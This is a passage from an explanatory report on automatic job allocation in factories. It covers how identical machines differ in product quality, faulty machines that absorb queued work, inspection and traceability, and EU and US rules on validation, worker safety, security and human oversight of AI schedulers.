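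Another method is to learn from people's decisions without asking for their reasons. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer trained a separate model on the past prices of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer. In a field experiment, they showed each salesperson the recommendations of that person's own model and let them adjust their prices. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation on the same work, recommends keeping the expert for decisions that need human judgement. A factory could build a similar model of a planner, who would then handle only the unusual jobs.

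A model trained this way can copy mistakes as easily as good judgement. At the conveyor plant, many jobs took longer because the belt was nearly empty towards the end. A model that learned to imitate those schedules would probably leave the belt nearly empty too. It could also follow unwritten constraints that no longer apply. If planners avoided printer C for a year because of a fault, the model might keep avoiding it after the repair.

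Even a model trained on correct decisions can choose badly if the data omit the reasons for them. Suppose the blue station is out of order 10% of the time, and operators correctly run a yellow part instead of a blue one whenever it is. The training data include the colours but not the state of the station. A model that reproduces the operators' choices in the same proportions will pick yellow 10% of the time, whether or not the station is working. It will be wrong in 18% of cases, because in 9% it sends a blue part to a broken station and in another 9% it delays a blue part unnecessarily. A rule that always chose blue would be wrong in only 10%.

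A scheduler trained in a simulator doesn't copy old schedules, but it learns from someone's assumptions about the factory instead of the factory's history. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* used artificial data and warns that this may make a scheduler look more robust than it is, because real factories have more extreme delays and more problems that occur together. An operator who has dealt with a few of these disruptions may know which problems tend to occur together.

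Operators' knowledge is harder to collect once jobs are released automatically. Operators who no longer choose jobs have fewer occasions to explain how they would choose, and over time they may lose some of their skill at choosing. A plant that wants a record of their reasons should start logging them before it automates release.

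## Product quality when software chooses the machine

An operator may move a job because one machine makes that part badly while another of the same model makes it well. Scheduling software often treats machines of the same model as interchangeable. If they aren't, moving a job to a free machine can change the product as well as the delivery time.

### Why identical machines make different parts

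In *A Collaborative Process Parameter Recommender System for Fleets of Networked Manufacturing Machines*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on ten Creality Ender-3 Pro desktop printers. This model comes as a kit, and a different person had assembled each printer, so alignment and belt tension varied. Some had also been used more than others. Each printer made a hollow 20 mm cube at each of 35 combinations of speed and acceleration, using the same brand and colour of plastic in the same room.

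A printer that changes direction quickly vibrates and leaves ripples near the corners, a defect called ringing. The researchers scanned two sides of every cube with a laser and calculated roughness from how far the surface deviated from its mean height. The settings affected print quality very differently from one printer to the next, which the researchers attribute to the printers' different vibrations.

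They then combined roughness and printing time in a single score. If q is a cube's roughness and t its printing time, each divided by that printer's own worst value, the score is

−(wq + (1 − w)t), where w = 0.78(e^(0.82q) − 1).

A higher score is better. The weight on roughness, w, is about 0.14 for a cube a fifth as rough as the printer's roughest and 0.99 for the roughest, so speed matters most when the surface is already smooth. The formula compares each printer only with itself, so the scores can be used to choose settings for a printer but not to find which of the ten makes the smoothest cube. A scheduler would need that information to place a demanding job.

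Trying 35 settings on every machine is impractical for a farm with hundreds of printers. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether printers could learn from each other's results. They put the scores in a table with a row for each printer and a column for each setting, hid 55% of the entries, and had software estimate the missing ones. The method, called matrix completion, assumes that a few patterns explain most of the table. With three patterns, the estimate for printer k at setting j is

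a(k,1)·b(j,1) + a(k,2)·b(j,2) + a(k,3)·b(j,3).

The b values describe how each pattern changes with the setting, and the a values describe how strongly each printer follows that pattern. The software chooses both sets of values to fit the known scores. Each printer then tries the setting with the highest estimated score, and the software adds the result to the table and estimates again.

With shared data, a printer needed an average of 5.7 trials to reach its best setting, compared with 9.8 using only its own data. The trials were replays of cubes the researchers had already printed. Each printer also began with about 16 known results, and counting those as trials reduces the saving from 42% to about 16%. Three of the ten printers took slightly longer with shared data, although the paper's text mentions only one exception. When only five printers could run a trial in each round, sharing cut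 the average from 15.2 rounds to 9.2. But one printer that found its best setting in 14 rounds using only its own data had still not found it after 19 rounds with shared data.

Other printers of the same model are a useful but sometimes misleading guide to how a printer will behave. A job that moves to another printer should therefore use the new printer's settings. If the job file fixes the speed at a value tuned for the first printer, the second may finish on time but produce a rippled part.

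The right settings also depend on the part. Samani and Atkeson (2026) note in *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* that settings reported as optimal often don't transfer to other printing set-ups or objects, and Wang and colleagues tested only one shape in one plastic. Asking a chatbot for new settings is risky. When Samani and Atkeson asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro for settings for 100 parts, a checking program flagged 15% of each model's settings as likely to fail, compared with 6% of the printer's defaults. The program flagged none when a language model only guided an optimiser, but the optimiser had used that same program to search for good settings, and nobody printed the parts.

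### What a scheduler can enforce

Factories that can't tolerate this variation document which machines may make which products. Machine qualification covers one machine and one product, while process validation covers the whole process, including settings, materials and staff, and shows that it consistently gives the planned result. Validation matters most where inspection can't confirm that a part is good. For example, testing the strength of a sterile seal means tearing it open. ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical device makers, requires validation in such cases because "deficiencies become apparent only after the product is in use", according to the clause quoted in BONEZONE's *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*.

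| Control | What a scheduler can enforce | When the evidence needs renewing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine qualification | Nothing directly, but it determines the approved-machine list | After major repairs, a move or significant wear |
| Process validation | The validated settings and materials | After a change to the process |
| Approved-machine list | A ban on every machine not listed | Whenever a qualification lapses |
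| Waiting-time limit | A maximum gap between two steps | When the material or either step changes |
| Inspection | A hold until a result arrives | When the gauge or the sampling plan changes |
| Traceability | A refusal to start a job with no batch number | After a change to the software that keeps the records |

The approved-machine list is the easiest of these to encode. It takes one line for each forbidden pairing, like the rule about printer C in the six-job example.

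Waiting-time limits need slightly more. In a chip plant, a freshly cleaned wafer picks up contamination and a thin layer of oxide while it waits, so engineers limit the time before it enters the furnace. If W(j, k) is the longest permitted wait after operation k of job j, the condition is

S(j, k+1) − S(j, k) − p(j, k) ≤ W(j, k),

where S is a start time and p a processing time, as before. Suppose the limit is six hours and a furnace that takes one batch at a time has just begun a four-hour run. It can take another batch in four hours and the next in eight. A rule that keeps the cleaning station busy will clean both batches straight away, and the second will then wait about eight hours. With the constraint, the scheduler delays the second cleaning by two hours. It can't help if the furnace breaks down after the cleaning, so the plant also needs a procedure for late batches, such as cleaning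 them again or holding them for an engineer.

All of this depends on the approved-machine list being current. Suppose a powder booth sprays six jobs an hour, a mechanic replaces its pump at 10 a.m., and the scheduler next reads the list at midnight. The booth could paint 84 jobs before its status changes. Each allocation would satisfy the constraints, but an operator who had seen the mechanic at work might have held the first job.

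Planners are likely to notice if the list wrongly excludes a machine that someone has already retested, because a good machine stands idle while queues grow elsewhere. Leaving an unqualified machine on the list has no effect that is as easy to see.

It is safer if a maintenance order automatically takes the machine off the list and the machine returns only after somebody records a successful test. Minor repairs, such as changing a light bulb, should not trigger this, because they would stop production unnecessarily. ISO 13485 lets the company decide which repairs do, but the clause reproduced in *7.5.6 Validation of processes for production and service provision* requires written procedures for revalidation, including the criteria for when to do it. Machines of the same model also begin to perform differently as they wear, so an approval should probably have an end date even if nobody has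 worked on the machine.

The same clause covers software used in production. A company must validate it in proportion to the risk, before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software "or its application". A new version of a scheduler would presumably count as a change, and so might using the old version for a new product. This could be a problem for learned schedulers. Micron's supplier retrains its policies and releases them automatically, but a device maker that did the same would have to revalidate every version or justify in advance why most didn't need it.

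### The machine that fails fastest gets the most work

Suppose ten machines share a long queue, and the scheduler gives the next job to whichever machine is free first. Nine of them each finish one job an hour. The tenth has a fault that aborts every job after five minutes, and it then signals that it is free. In an hour, the nine working machines take nine jobs in total and the faulty one takes twelve, or 57% of all the jobs.

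More generally, if n sound machines take time T per job and the faulty one fails after time f, its share is

(T/f) ÷ (n + T/f).

If the faulty machine failed after one minute, it would get 87% of the jobs. Even in a plant with 99 sound machines, it would get 11% if it failed after five minutes.

With 210 jobs waiting, the queue would be empty after ten hours, with 90 jobs finished and 120 aborted. Ten sound machines would have needed 21 hours, so a manager who watched only the queue length would think the day had gone very well. If the software returns aborted jobs to the queue, the sound machines finish them all in about 23 hours. By then, each job has failed 1.3 times on average, and each failed attempt may have spoiled some material. A person loading the faulty tenth machine by hand would probably have stopped after two or three aborted jobs.

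The best-documented cases come from computing clusters, where a scheduler distributes calculations among many computers. If jobs keep ending on one computer at too high a rate, administrators call it a black hole. *Handle host-level job exceptions*, an older manual page for the LSF cluster scheduler, also uses the term "job-eating" hosts. LSF can close such a computer and email the administrator, but only if someone has configured it to check for the problem.

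Betts (2017), in *startd job count limit to limit the damage of black holes*, asked other users of a scheduler called HTCondor for help with the same fault. A wrongly configured new computer could drain his queue without doing any useful work, because HTCondor counted each immediate failure as a successful completion. The fault still occurs. Meeting notes from November 2025 by US ATLAS, the American arm of a particle-physics collaboration, list a computer that became a black hole when someone upgraded HTCondor.

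Counting failures is the obvious remedy, but the threshold has to suit the work. LSF's example sets the limit at 20 ended jobs per five-minute check, and a manual from EGI, a European computing network, uses 20 in ten minutes. The faulty machine in the factory ends one job in five minutes and two in ten, so neither rule would close it. Closing a machine after two failures in a row would work better here, because it would take the faulty machine out of use within ten minutes. If sound machines fail on 2% of jobs at random, the chance that any two consecutive jobs both fail is only 1 in 2,500.

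If a machine reports failed jobs as successes, a failure count won't reveal the problem, but short run times may. HTCondor's *Machine ClassAd Attributes* lists, for each computer, the number of jobs that ended in the last 20 minutes and their average duration. The tenth machine would show four jobs averaging five minutes, when a job should take an hour. LSF can also flag jobs that end too soon, but according to its *Handle job exceptions in queues*, it does so only when they exit abnormally, so it would miss failures like the ones Betts described.

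The software can quarantine a machine it has identified as bad. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) gives the aim as "no second job failure from a bad node", where a node is one computer. Periodic checks look for faults such as processor errors. The software removes a computer with a severe fault at once and sends its jobs elsewhere, but lets one with a milder fault finish its current job first. A factory can't copy this directly because an interrupted part, such as a half-coated bracket, may be scrap, whereas an interrupted calculation can start again on another computer and lose only time.

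*RUNMON-RIFT* (2021), a paper on software that manages gravitational-wave calculations, reports a test of automatically excluding faulty computers. The researchers deliberately made computers fail if their names met a condition, such as ending in 5. The software excluded many computers at first, so later jobs ran on a pool with fewer faulty ones. But a short list of excluded computers doesn't mean that the damage is small. In some rounds, most jobs failed while the software excluded very few computers, because a few faulty computers had taken most of the work.

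Quarantine can also close working machines when the job is at fault. If a drawing contains an error that makes every machine abort, a rule that closes machines after failures will close them one after another. The software should hold any job that has failed on two different machines and let a person look at it.

A person should usually decide when a machine returns to service, since one that returns after a fixed delay will start aborting jobs again. Betts wanted to allow a new computer only one job until it was shown to work. In a factory, that would mean inspecting a machine's first part before assigning it a second. *Guard* (2026) deals with computers whose faults have no immediately visible cause. Its repair process is suited to automation, but when a computer came back for repair for the third time in a week, a person marked it for replacement.

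### A drifting machine looks healthy

None of these remedies works against a machine that makes every part slightly wrong in the normal time, because it aborts no jobs and its job durations look right. A printer with a loose belt can finish a rippled cube on schedule, and Wang and colleagues found the ripples only by scanning the cubes afterwards. The scheduler may even favour a bad setting, because higher speeds usually mean shorter prints and rougher surfaces. A policy rewarded only for time will tend to choose whichever printer runs fast and rough.

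Better sensors help with some defects. Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani (2024) point out in *LLM-3D Print* that many defects, such as fine strings of plastic or slight separation between layers, leave too weak a physical signal for accelerometers and similar sensors. Their system pauses the printer after each layer, photographs the part from above and in front, and has a language model look for defects and correct the settings. This can catch only visible defects, so a part that looks perfect may still be weak inside.

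How a plant picks parts to inspect also affects how quickly it catches a drifting machine. Suppose it inspects 5% of its output and inspection always finds the defect. If inspectors take every twentieth part from each machine, they catch a drifting machine by its twentieth bad part at the latest. If they pick 5% of the whole plant's output at random, there is a 13% chance that they inspect none of the machine's first 40 bad parts. Both methods inspect the same share of parts, but sampling by machine requires inspectors to know which machine made each part.

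Recording which machine made each part also limits the size of a recall. If ten machines shared 1,000 parts equally and one was faulty throughout, the company has to recall 100 parts if it has those records and all 1,000 if it doesn't. Under the old arrangement, people might have remembered that one machine always made the blue brackets. They can't rely on memory once software can move any job at any time. For each step, the record should show the machine actually used (the planned one may have broken down), its settings and its qualification status at the time. The scheduler version is worth recording too, in case the mistake was in the allocation.

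### Where regulated industries require a person

The most recent rule change is for medical devices, where a new US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quality regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, explains that the regulation incorporates ISO 13485, but that a certificate of conformance to the standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from inspection. Inspectors may now also read internal audits, which they couldn't do under the old rules. If an audit finds that the scheduler was using an outdated list of machines, the company should expect the regulator to see that finding.

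The FDA's inspection programme, which took effect the same day, requires manufacturers to validate processes and revalidate them after changes, as appropriate. They must also record a unique identifier for each device or batch. For devices that support or sustain life, the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR also apply the standard's traceability requirements for implants. An identifier helps a company find the devices it has sold, but tracing them to the machine that made them requires a separate link in the production records.

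These rules require human involvement at the start and end of production. At the start, the company needs criteria for reviewing and approving each process. The former US rules were more explicit. As worded in RAPS's *Setting up a Quality Management System*, they required validation records to include the approver's signature and the date. At the end, ISO 13485 requires a record of who authorised the finished product to go out. In between, the validation clause requires evidence about machines, staff and software, but doesn't require anyone to approve the choice between two validated machines. A device maker could therefore release jobs automatically if its evidence covers the scheduler and every machine it can choose.

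Medicines follow a similar pattern, but the final decision is stricter. In the European Union, a Qualified Person, a specialist with legally defined training, must certify each batch before it goes on sale. Software cannot do this in their place. But the certification concerns the finished batch and does not require the Qualified Person to have chosen the tablet press.

In July 2025, the European Commission published draft rules for AI as Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, and it took comments until October. The draft is not binding, and the final wording may differ. It covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, it would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It also says that companies should not use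 generative AI, including large language models, for critical applications.

Whether a scheduler is critical in this sense is debatable. If it only chooses between presses that the plant has qualified for the product, a mistake mostly causes delay. But if it also picks the settings, or its choice determines how long a sterile solution waits, it probably does affect quality. A learned policy would then have to stop learning once in use and always take its highest-scoring action.

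Under the draft, a company may test a model less thoroughly if a person uses its output to make the decision. In return, the company must keep records of the review, which may mean checking every output, and must monitor the person's performance as it would for any other manual process. The draft therefore accepts human approval as a source of assurance only if the company has evidence that it works, which a planner who clicks "accept" on every schedule wouldn't provide.

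Aerospace manufacturers call a process "special" if later inspection can't verify its result, as with heat treatment and some kinds of welding. AS9100, the industry's quality standard, calls for criteria for approving such processes, approved equipment, qualified people and conditions for keeping the approval. Many aircraft makers also require suppliers to hold accreditation from Nadcap, an industry programme that audits these processes. For a furnace, the evidence includes regular surveys of how evenly it heats. If a survey is overdue, the scheduler should treat the furnace as unavailable, even if it has the shortest queue.

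Here too, people approve the process and the equipment in advance, and the standard doesn't require a new decision for each batch that goes into an approved furnace. Some customer contracts are stricter. They specify the machine and settings for a critical part and require the customer's consent to any change. Moving the job to an identical furnace without that consent breaches the contract even if the part is perfect, so the scheduler needs a constraint to prevent it.

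### Liability for a defective part

If a defective part reaches a customer and hurts someone, the manufacturer is the most likely target of a claim. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products placed on the market after that date. Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. This is true whether a planner or a program sent the bracket to the bad machine, so neither human approval nor a careful choice of software is a defence in itself.

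The directive makes records more valuable. If a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but that is difficult without knowing which machine made the part. Good records can also count against the manufacturer, for instance by showing that the machine's qualification had lapsed a week before it made the part.

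The liability of the company that supplied the scheduler is less certain. The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole. But a component has to be part of the product or connected to it, and a program that only decided where to paint a bracket is arguably neither. A claimant could try to argue that the scheduler was itself a defective product that caused the injury, but suing the bracket's manufacturer would be much simpler. The manufacturer would then have to recover its loss from the supplier, and the amount may depend on which of them their contract made responsible for updating the list of approved machines.

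The directive also leaves out some losses that matter to factories. It covers death, injury and damage to property, but not damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for business. If a weak bracket breaks and wrecks another company's packaging line, that company has to rely on its contract or on other national law. Most of the cost of a wrong allocation, such as scrap, rework and late deliveries, falls outside product liability and stays with the plant that released the job.

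## Worker safety, security and what the law requires

A job that starts at the wrong moment can injure the operator immediately, whereas a badly made bracket may injure a customer months after it leaves the plant. Whether the choice of machine contributes to the operator's injury depends largely on safety equipment that works independently of the scheduler.

### Why a choice of machine should be harmless

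A machining centre has a door between the operator and the cutting tool. Opening the door triggers an interlock, a switch wired into the machine's safety circuit, which stops the moving parts. Pressing the emergency stop button also stops them. If the scheduler sends a start command while the door is open, the machine does not start, whether the command came from a planner, a learned policy or a faulty program.

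People who work inside a machine need more protection than a switch on a door. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally requires lockout, in which the worker turns off the supply at a switch that physically breaks the circuit, fastens the switch with a personal padlock and keeps the key. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised load, and checks that the machine is dead. The rule is called lockout/tagout because a warning tag may replace the lock in some cases.

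Under that rule, push buttons and other parts of the control circuit don't count as isolation. A "hold" in the scheduling software is even further from the power supply, so it can't count either. An operator who marks a machine as unavailable on a screen and then reaches inside is relying on every program in the plant to handle that status correctly.

ISO 14118, the international standard on unexpected start-up, covers starts caused by control faults, by someone touching a control at the wrong moment and by power returning after a cut. According to the standard, a start in a normal automatic cycle may also surprise the person beside the machine, in which case guards have to protect them. A scheduled job can start this way without any fault.

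The best safety argument for automatic release is that working guards and lockout protect workers no matter who released the job, and a planner approving schedules in an office won't make up for guards or lockout that fail. This argument assumes that workers lock out every time and that a guard can stop the danger.

### Starting a machine with someone inside

Clearing a jam may take less time than locking out the machine, so people are tempted to skip the lock. OSHA's lockout rule covers clearing jams when the worker has to bypass a guard or reach into a danger zone. It exempts minor, routine tasks during production if the worker has other effective protection, but people can misjudge whether the exemption applies.

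In June 2016, a production line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Alabama. According to OSHA, Regina Elsea and three colleagues had entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault when the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. She died of her injuries. OSHA blamed the company's failure to follow lockout procedures.

An older case more closely resembles automatic release. In 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automatic retrieval system wasn't working properly. The system was still running, and part of it struck and killed him. His family sued the manufacturer over missing safety devices, and a jury awarded them $10 million. Neither accident was attributed to a scheduler, and two accidents can't show how often automatic starts injure people.

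They do show how a scheduler could contribute. A jammed machine normally reports a fault and receives no work. When the worker pulls out the stuck part, the sensor clears and the machine reports that it is ready. Under the OPC Foundation's job-control standard, a job already in the AllowedToStart state may then begin by itself, possibly while the worker's arm is still inside the machine.

A machine is unlikely to start while someone is clearing a jam if that person is the only one who can press start. But if start commands arrive automatically every ten minutes, and a worker reaches in for three minutes at a random moment with the guard bypassed and no lock, there is a 30% chance that a command arrives during those three minutes. A working interlock or a padlock would reduce the danger to almost nothing in both cases, so automatic release adds the most risk in plants that already have poor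 safety habits.

The remedy is for the machine to block all starts after a fault or an opened guard until someone resets it from a place where they can see inside. The scheduler can still release ordinary jobs automatically, and people need to walk to the machine only after a stoppage.

A warning before each start also helps, and it can affect whether a safety rule applies. In 1996, a US appeals court held that OSHA's lockout rule did not cover certain General Motors machines because their start-up sequence gave workers enough warning to get clear. A plant would be unwise to rely on a horn alone, since a worker may be wearing ear protection or have a sleeve caught in the machine.

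### Fumes, overdue maintenance and the pace of work

Guards are less useful when the job itself is dangerous on a particular machine. Suppose four of ten printers stand in an enclosure with extraction, and a job uses a plastic that gives off harmful fumes. The scheduler needs the condition x(j, m) = 0 for the other six printers. This is the same kind of rule as the ban on printer C, but if it is broken, the part can pass every inspection while the operator breathes the fumes, and any illness may take years to appear.

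A plant can build some of this protection into the machines instead of relying on the scheduler. A printer could read a chip on the plastic's cartridge and heat the plastic only if a sensor detects airflow. If the scheduler sent the job to a printer without airflow, the job would only be delayed. The sensor wouldn't detect a filter of the wrong type for that plastic, though, so someone still has to check the equipment.

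Two jobs can also be safe separately and dangerous together, such as cleaning with a flammable solvent next to a welding station. If operations a and b must not overlap, one has to finish before the other starts:

S(a) + p(a) ≤ S(b) or S(b) + p(b) ≤ S(a).

This applies the condition for two operations on the same machine to operations on neighbouring machines. A solver can handle it easily, but a scheduler cannot apply it if its data describe each machine separately, without recording which machines are neighbours.

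Maintenance can suffer because it competes with paying work for the machine's time. Suppose a brake needs inspection every 500 running hours. A machine that runs eight hours a day reaches that point after about 62 days, so the plant inspects it every 60. If the scheduler then assigns the machine more jobs because it is the fastest, and it runs 16 hours a day, the brake will have run for 960 hours by the next inspection, even though nobody postponed it. The inspection should therefore be a hard constraint based on running hours. Software may then keep to the interval better than people, who can forget or be pressed by sales managers to delay.

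The remaining danger is to people who load and unload machines. Suppose an operator lifts a 12 kg part every three minutes for eight hours, or 160 parts. If better scheduling cuts the interval to two and a half minutes, the operator lifts 192 parts, and the daily total rises from 1,920 kg to 2,304 kg. The operator may have been using the lost pauses to rest. The coating-line simulation left out worker availability, so a policy trained in it would not learn to slow down for the operator. Robot loading, as at Shenyang Machine Tool, avoids this problem because the operator no longer lifts the parts.

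Human approval helps only if the approver can see the danger. A planner in an office may notice an overdue inspection or an impossible pace, but only someone nearby can see a worker's arm inside a machine. This supports having a local reset and a hold button more than it supports having a planner approve every schedule.

### One instruction for every machine

An operator who misreads a ticket endangers one job. But if somebody enters the wrong hazard class for a plastic used by twelve networked printers, and each printer starts a job every ten minutes, the error can affect 72 jobs in an hour. Software also passes on errors quickly, since a message could travel between two programs on the same computer in less than a tenth of a millisecond in Lin and colleagues' benchmarks.

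An automatic system would pass on a false instruction as quickly as a genuine one. Lin and colleagues state that they assume trusted parties run all the programs connected to their framework. Without access control, any program, even a compromised one, can send data to any other. They suggest three additions: a list of the programs allowed to use each type of data, a server that issues access tokens to new programs, and a gateway that checks both before passing data on. Security was not the paper's main subject, and its printers were emulated, so nobody was at risk. But a factory that copied the design without these additions would leave its machines open to any program on the system.

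Access control doesn't prevent an authorised scheduler from sending the wrong instruction or ensure that messages arrive. The messaging service in Lin and colleagues' prototype doesn't guarantee delivery, although they saw no losses in their tests and say that a more reliable service could replace it. A missing job assignment would waste some time, but someone could lose a hand if a stop command didn't arrive. Emergency stops should therefore use the machine's own safety circuit.

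Connections can also help contain attacks. In another demonstration in the paper, one program detected simulated attack traffic and a second automatically blocked the addresses it came from. The same link would cut off a harmless device just as quickly after a false alarm.

The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment when no human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

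This gives only limited support for human approval. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies address it to owners of critical infrastructure, such as water plants, whose failures can harm the public. It mainly concerns machine learning and language models, though the agencies say it may also apply to conventional automation. They ask owners to limit unattended control, which is weaker than asking for a signature on every job. For systems that change control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and changes of state as points where a person can step in, which is close to release within limits.

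CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model could still help write a scheduler's constraints, but it should not be used to decide whether a job needs extraction.

They also prefer systems in which the plant's network sends data out to the AI but gives it no lasting access to the network. A scheduler that only advises can work this way if a planner reads its schedule and enters the jobs separately. Automatic release needs a route back to the machines, which somebody then has to protect, although many plants that require approval already have such a route.

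CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. An investigator could then tell whether a program or a person gave a start command, which is difficult if the two look the same in the log and the comment field is empty. The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual work and to prepare for that return, which for manual release means making sure people can still do the job.

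### When a scheduler is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" AI systems. A scheduler could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, or if it is used to manage workers.

It first has to be an AI system. A fixed earliest-due-date rule almost certainly isn't one, and a learned policy almost certainly is. A conventional solver is harder to classify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some established optimisation methods, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation" in a new list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. So a supplier can't safely assume every solver is exempt.

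The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It narrows the definition of a safety component, which now covers a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

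Most schedulers that choose machines should therefore fall outside the definition of a safety component, provided that guards and interlocks make their mistakes harmless. If a booth's controller stops the booth from running without airflow, a scheduler that sends a toxic job there only causes a delay. If the plant has removed that check and relies on the scheduler to keep such jobs away, the scheduler's failure could poison someone. So the same software might be a safety component in one plant but not in another. The wording is barely ten weeks old, and courts have had little time to consider it.

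A dangerous scheduler is high-risk by this route only if it is also a component of a product covered by the Act's list of product laws, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. A scheduler that a machine builder sells inside a robotic cell could meet these conditions more easily than one a plant buys separately and runs on its own server. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that only the AI Act's definition of a safety component counts, even where a product law has its own. That commentary concerns a draft the Commission published in May, before the Omnibus changed the definition.

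A plant that gives an ordinary scheduler a high-risk purpose may take on the supplier's duties under the Act. The original supplier normally has to help by providing documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. A production manager who uses a queueing program as a safety barrier could therefore have to prove the program's safety without the supplier's help.

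### Allocating work to people

The Act separately lists certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk, including allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics. This probably covers software that sends a job to booth 2 because Ana, who works there, has loaded parts faster than Ben over the past month. The fact that Ana works at the booth is not enough on its own.

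| What the scheduler does | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a booth by queue length and changeover time | Not high-risk | It only improves performance |
| Acts as the only barrier between a toxic job and a booth without extraction | Possibly high-risk | Its failure would endanger people |
| Shares out jobs by each worker's past speed | High-risk | It allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
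| Shows workers only the jobs that their certificates allow | Unclear | A certificate may not be a personal characteristic |

Perevalova and colleagues' assembly-plant system takes account of a worker's intolerance to an adhesive. This protects the worker, but the intolerance is surely a personal characteristic, so using it could require an employer to treat the system as high-risk.

An exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task. It doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so it would be hard to claim for a scheduler that builds a record of each worker's speed. A supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 23 June, give examples of uses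 that qualify.

Angene (2026) reports in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Having a supervisor approve the software's list of who does what would therefore not necessarily take it out of the high-risk category. BRCC also expects task allocation to remain under regulatory scrutiny, though its *When does AI become “high-risk”?* is a brief commentary on a non-binding draft.

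### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, human oversight of high-risk systems must aim to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", as quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

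None of this requires a person to approve each job. The measures have to suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so it may be enough to have someone who watches the releases and can stop them. Article 14 supports this reading because it sets a stricter rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, and the article has no such requirement for schedulers.

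A plant where nobody watches the releases would have more trouble complying. So might one where the job starts the instant the software sends it, because an overseer can't reverse a decision after the bracket is painted. An overseer who rarely handles jobs might also fail to notice a bad one, and no design rule alone can solve that problem.

The Omnibus also delayed these duties. For high-risk uses in employment, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption also covers later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. It's unclear whether routine retraining of a learned scheduler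 would count as a significant design change. A supplier that retrains its policies as often as Micron's supplier does should find out before the deadline.

Companies that supply or use AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's risk category. The Omnibus softened this duty, and companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

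### Machinery rules from January 2027

A separate EU law, the Machinery Regulation, covers machines. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Article 14 therefore doesn't directly bind the supplier of a scheduler that is a high-risk safety component of a machine.

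The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and provide a consistent level of protection. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Nobody can yet know exactly what they will require of a scheduler. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, describes the overall change as a shift towards product-safety law. It advises manufacturers to carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available.

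Under the regulation, a machine may generally start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. But a machine in automatic mode may start, or restart after a stoppage, without anyone intervening, provided this creates no hazardous situation. The 2006 directive contains the same exception. So a scheduler may start a guarded machine at night without an operator, but not while a worker is inside with the guard bypassed.

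The regulation adds that connecting a machine to another device must not create a hazardous situation, and that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to cause one. The builder of a machine therefore can't rely, as the printer-fleet design does, on every program on the factory network being trustworthy.

These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, but a plant can become one by modifying a machine. For example, a plant might connect an old press to a scheduler that can start it remotely, which the builder never planned for. If this creates a new hazard that calls for an extra guard and a change to the press's safety controls, the plant will probably have made a "substantial modification". It would take on the manufacturer's obligations for the press, including a new safety assessment. A connection that only lets the scheduler read the machine's state is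 much less likely to count as a substantial modification.

### Whether a person has to release the job

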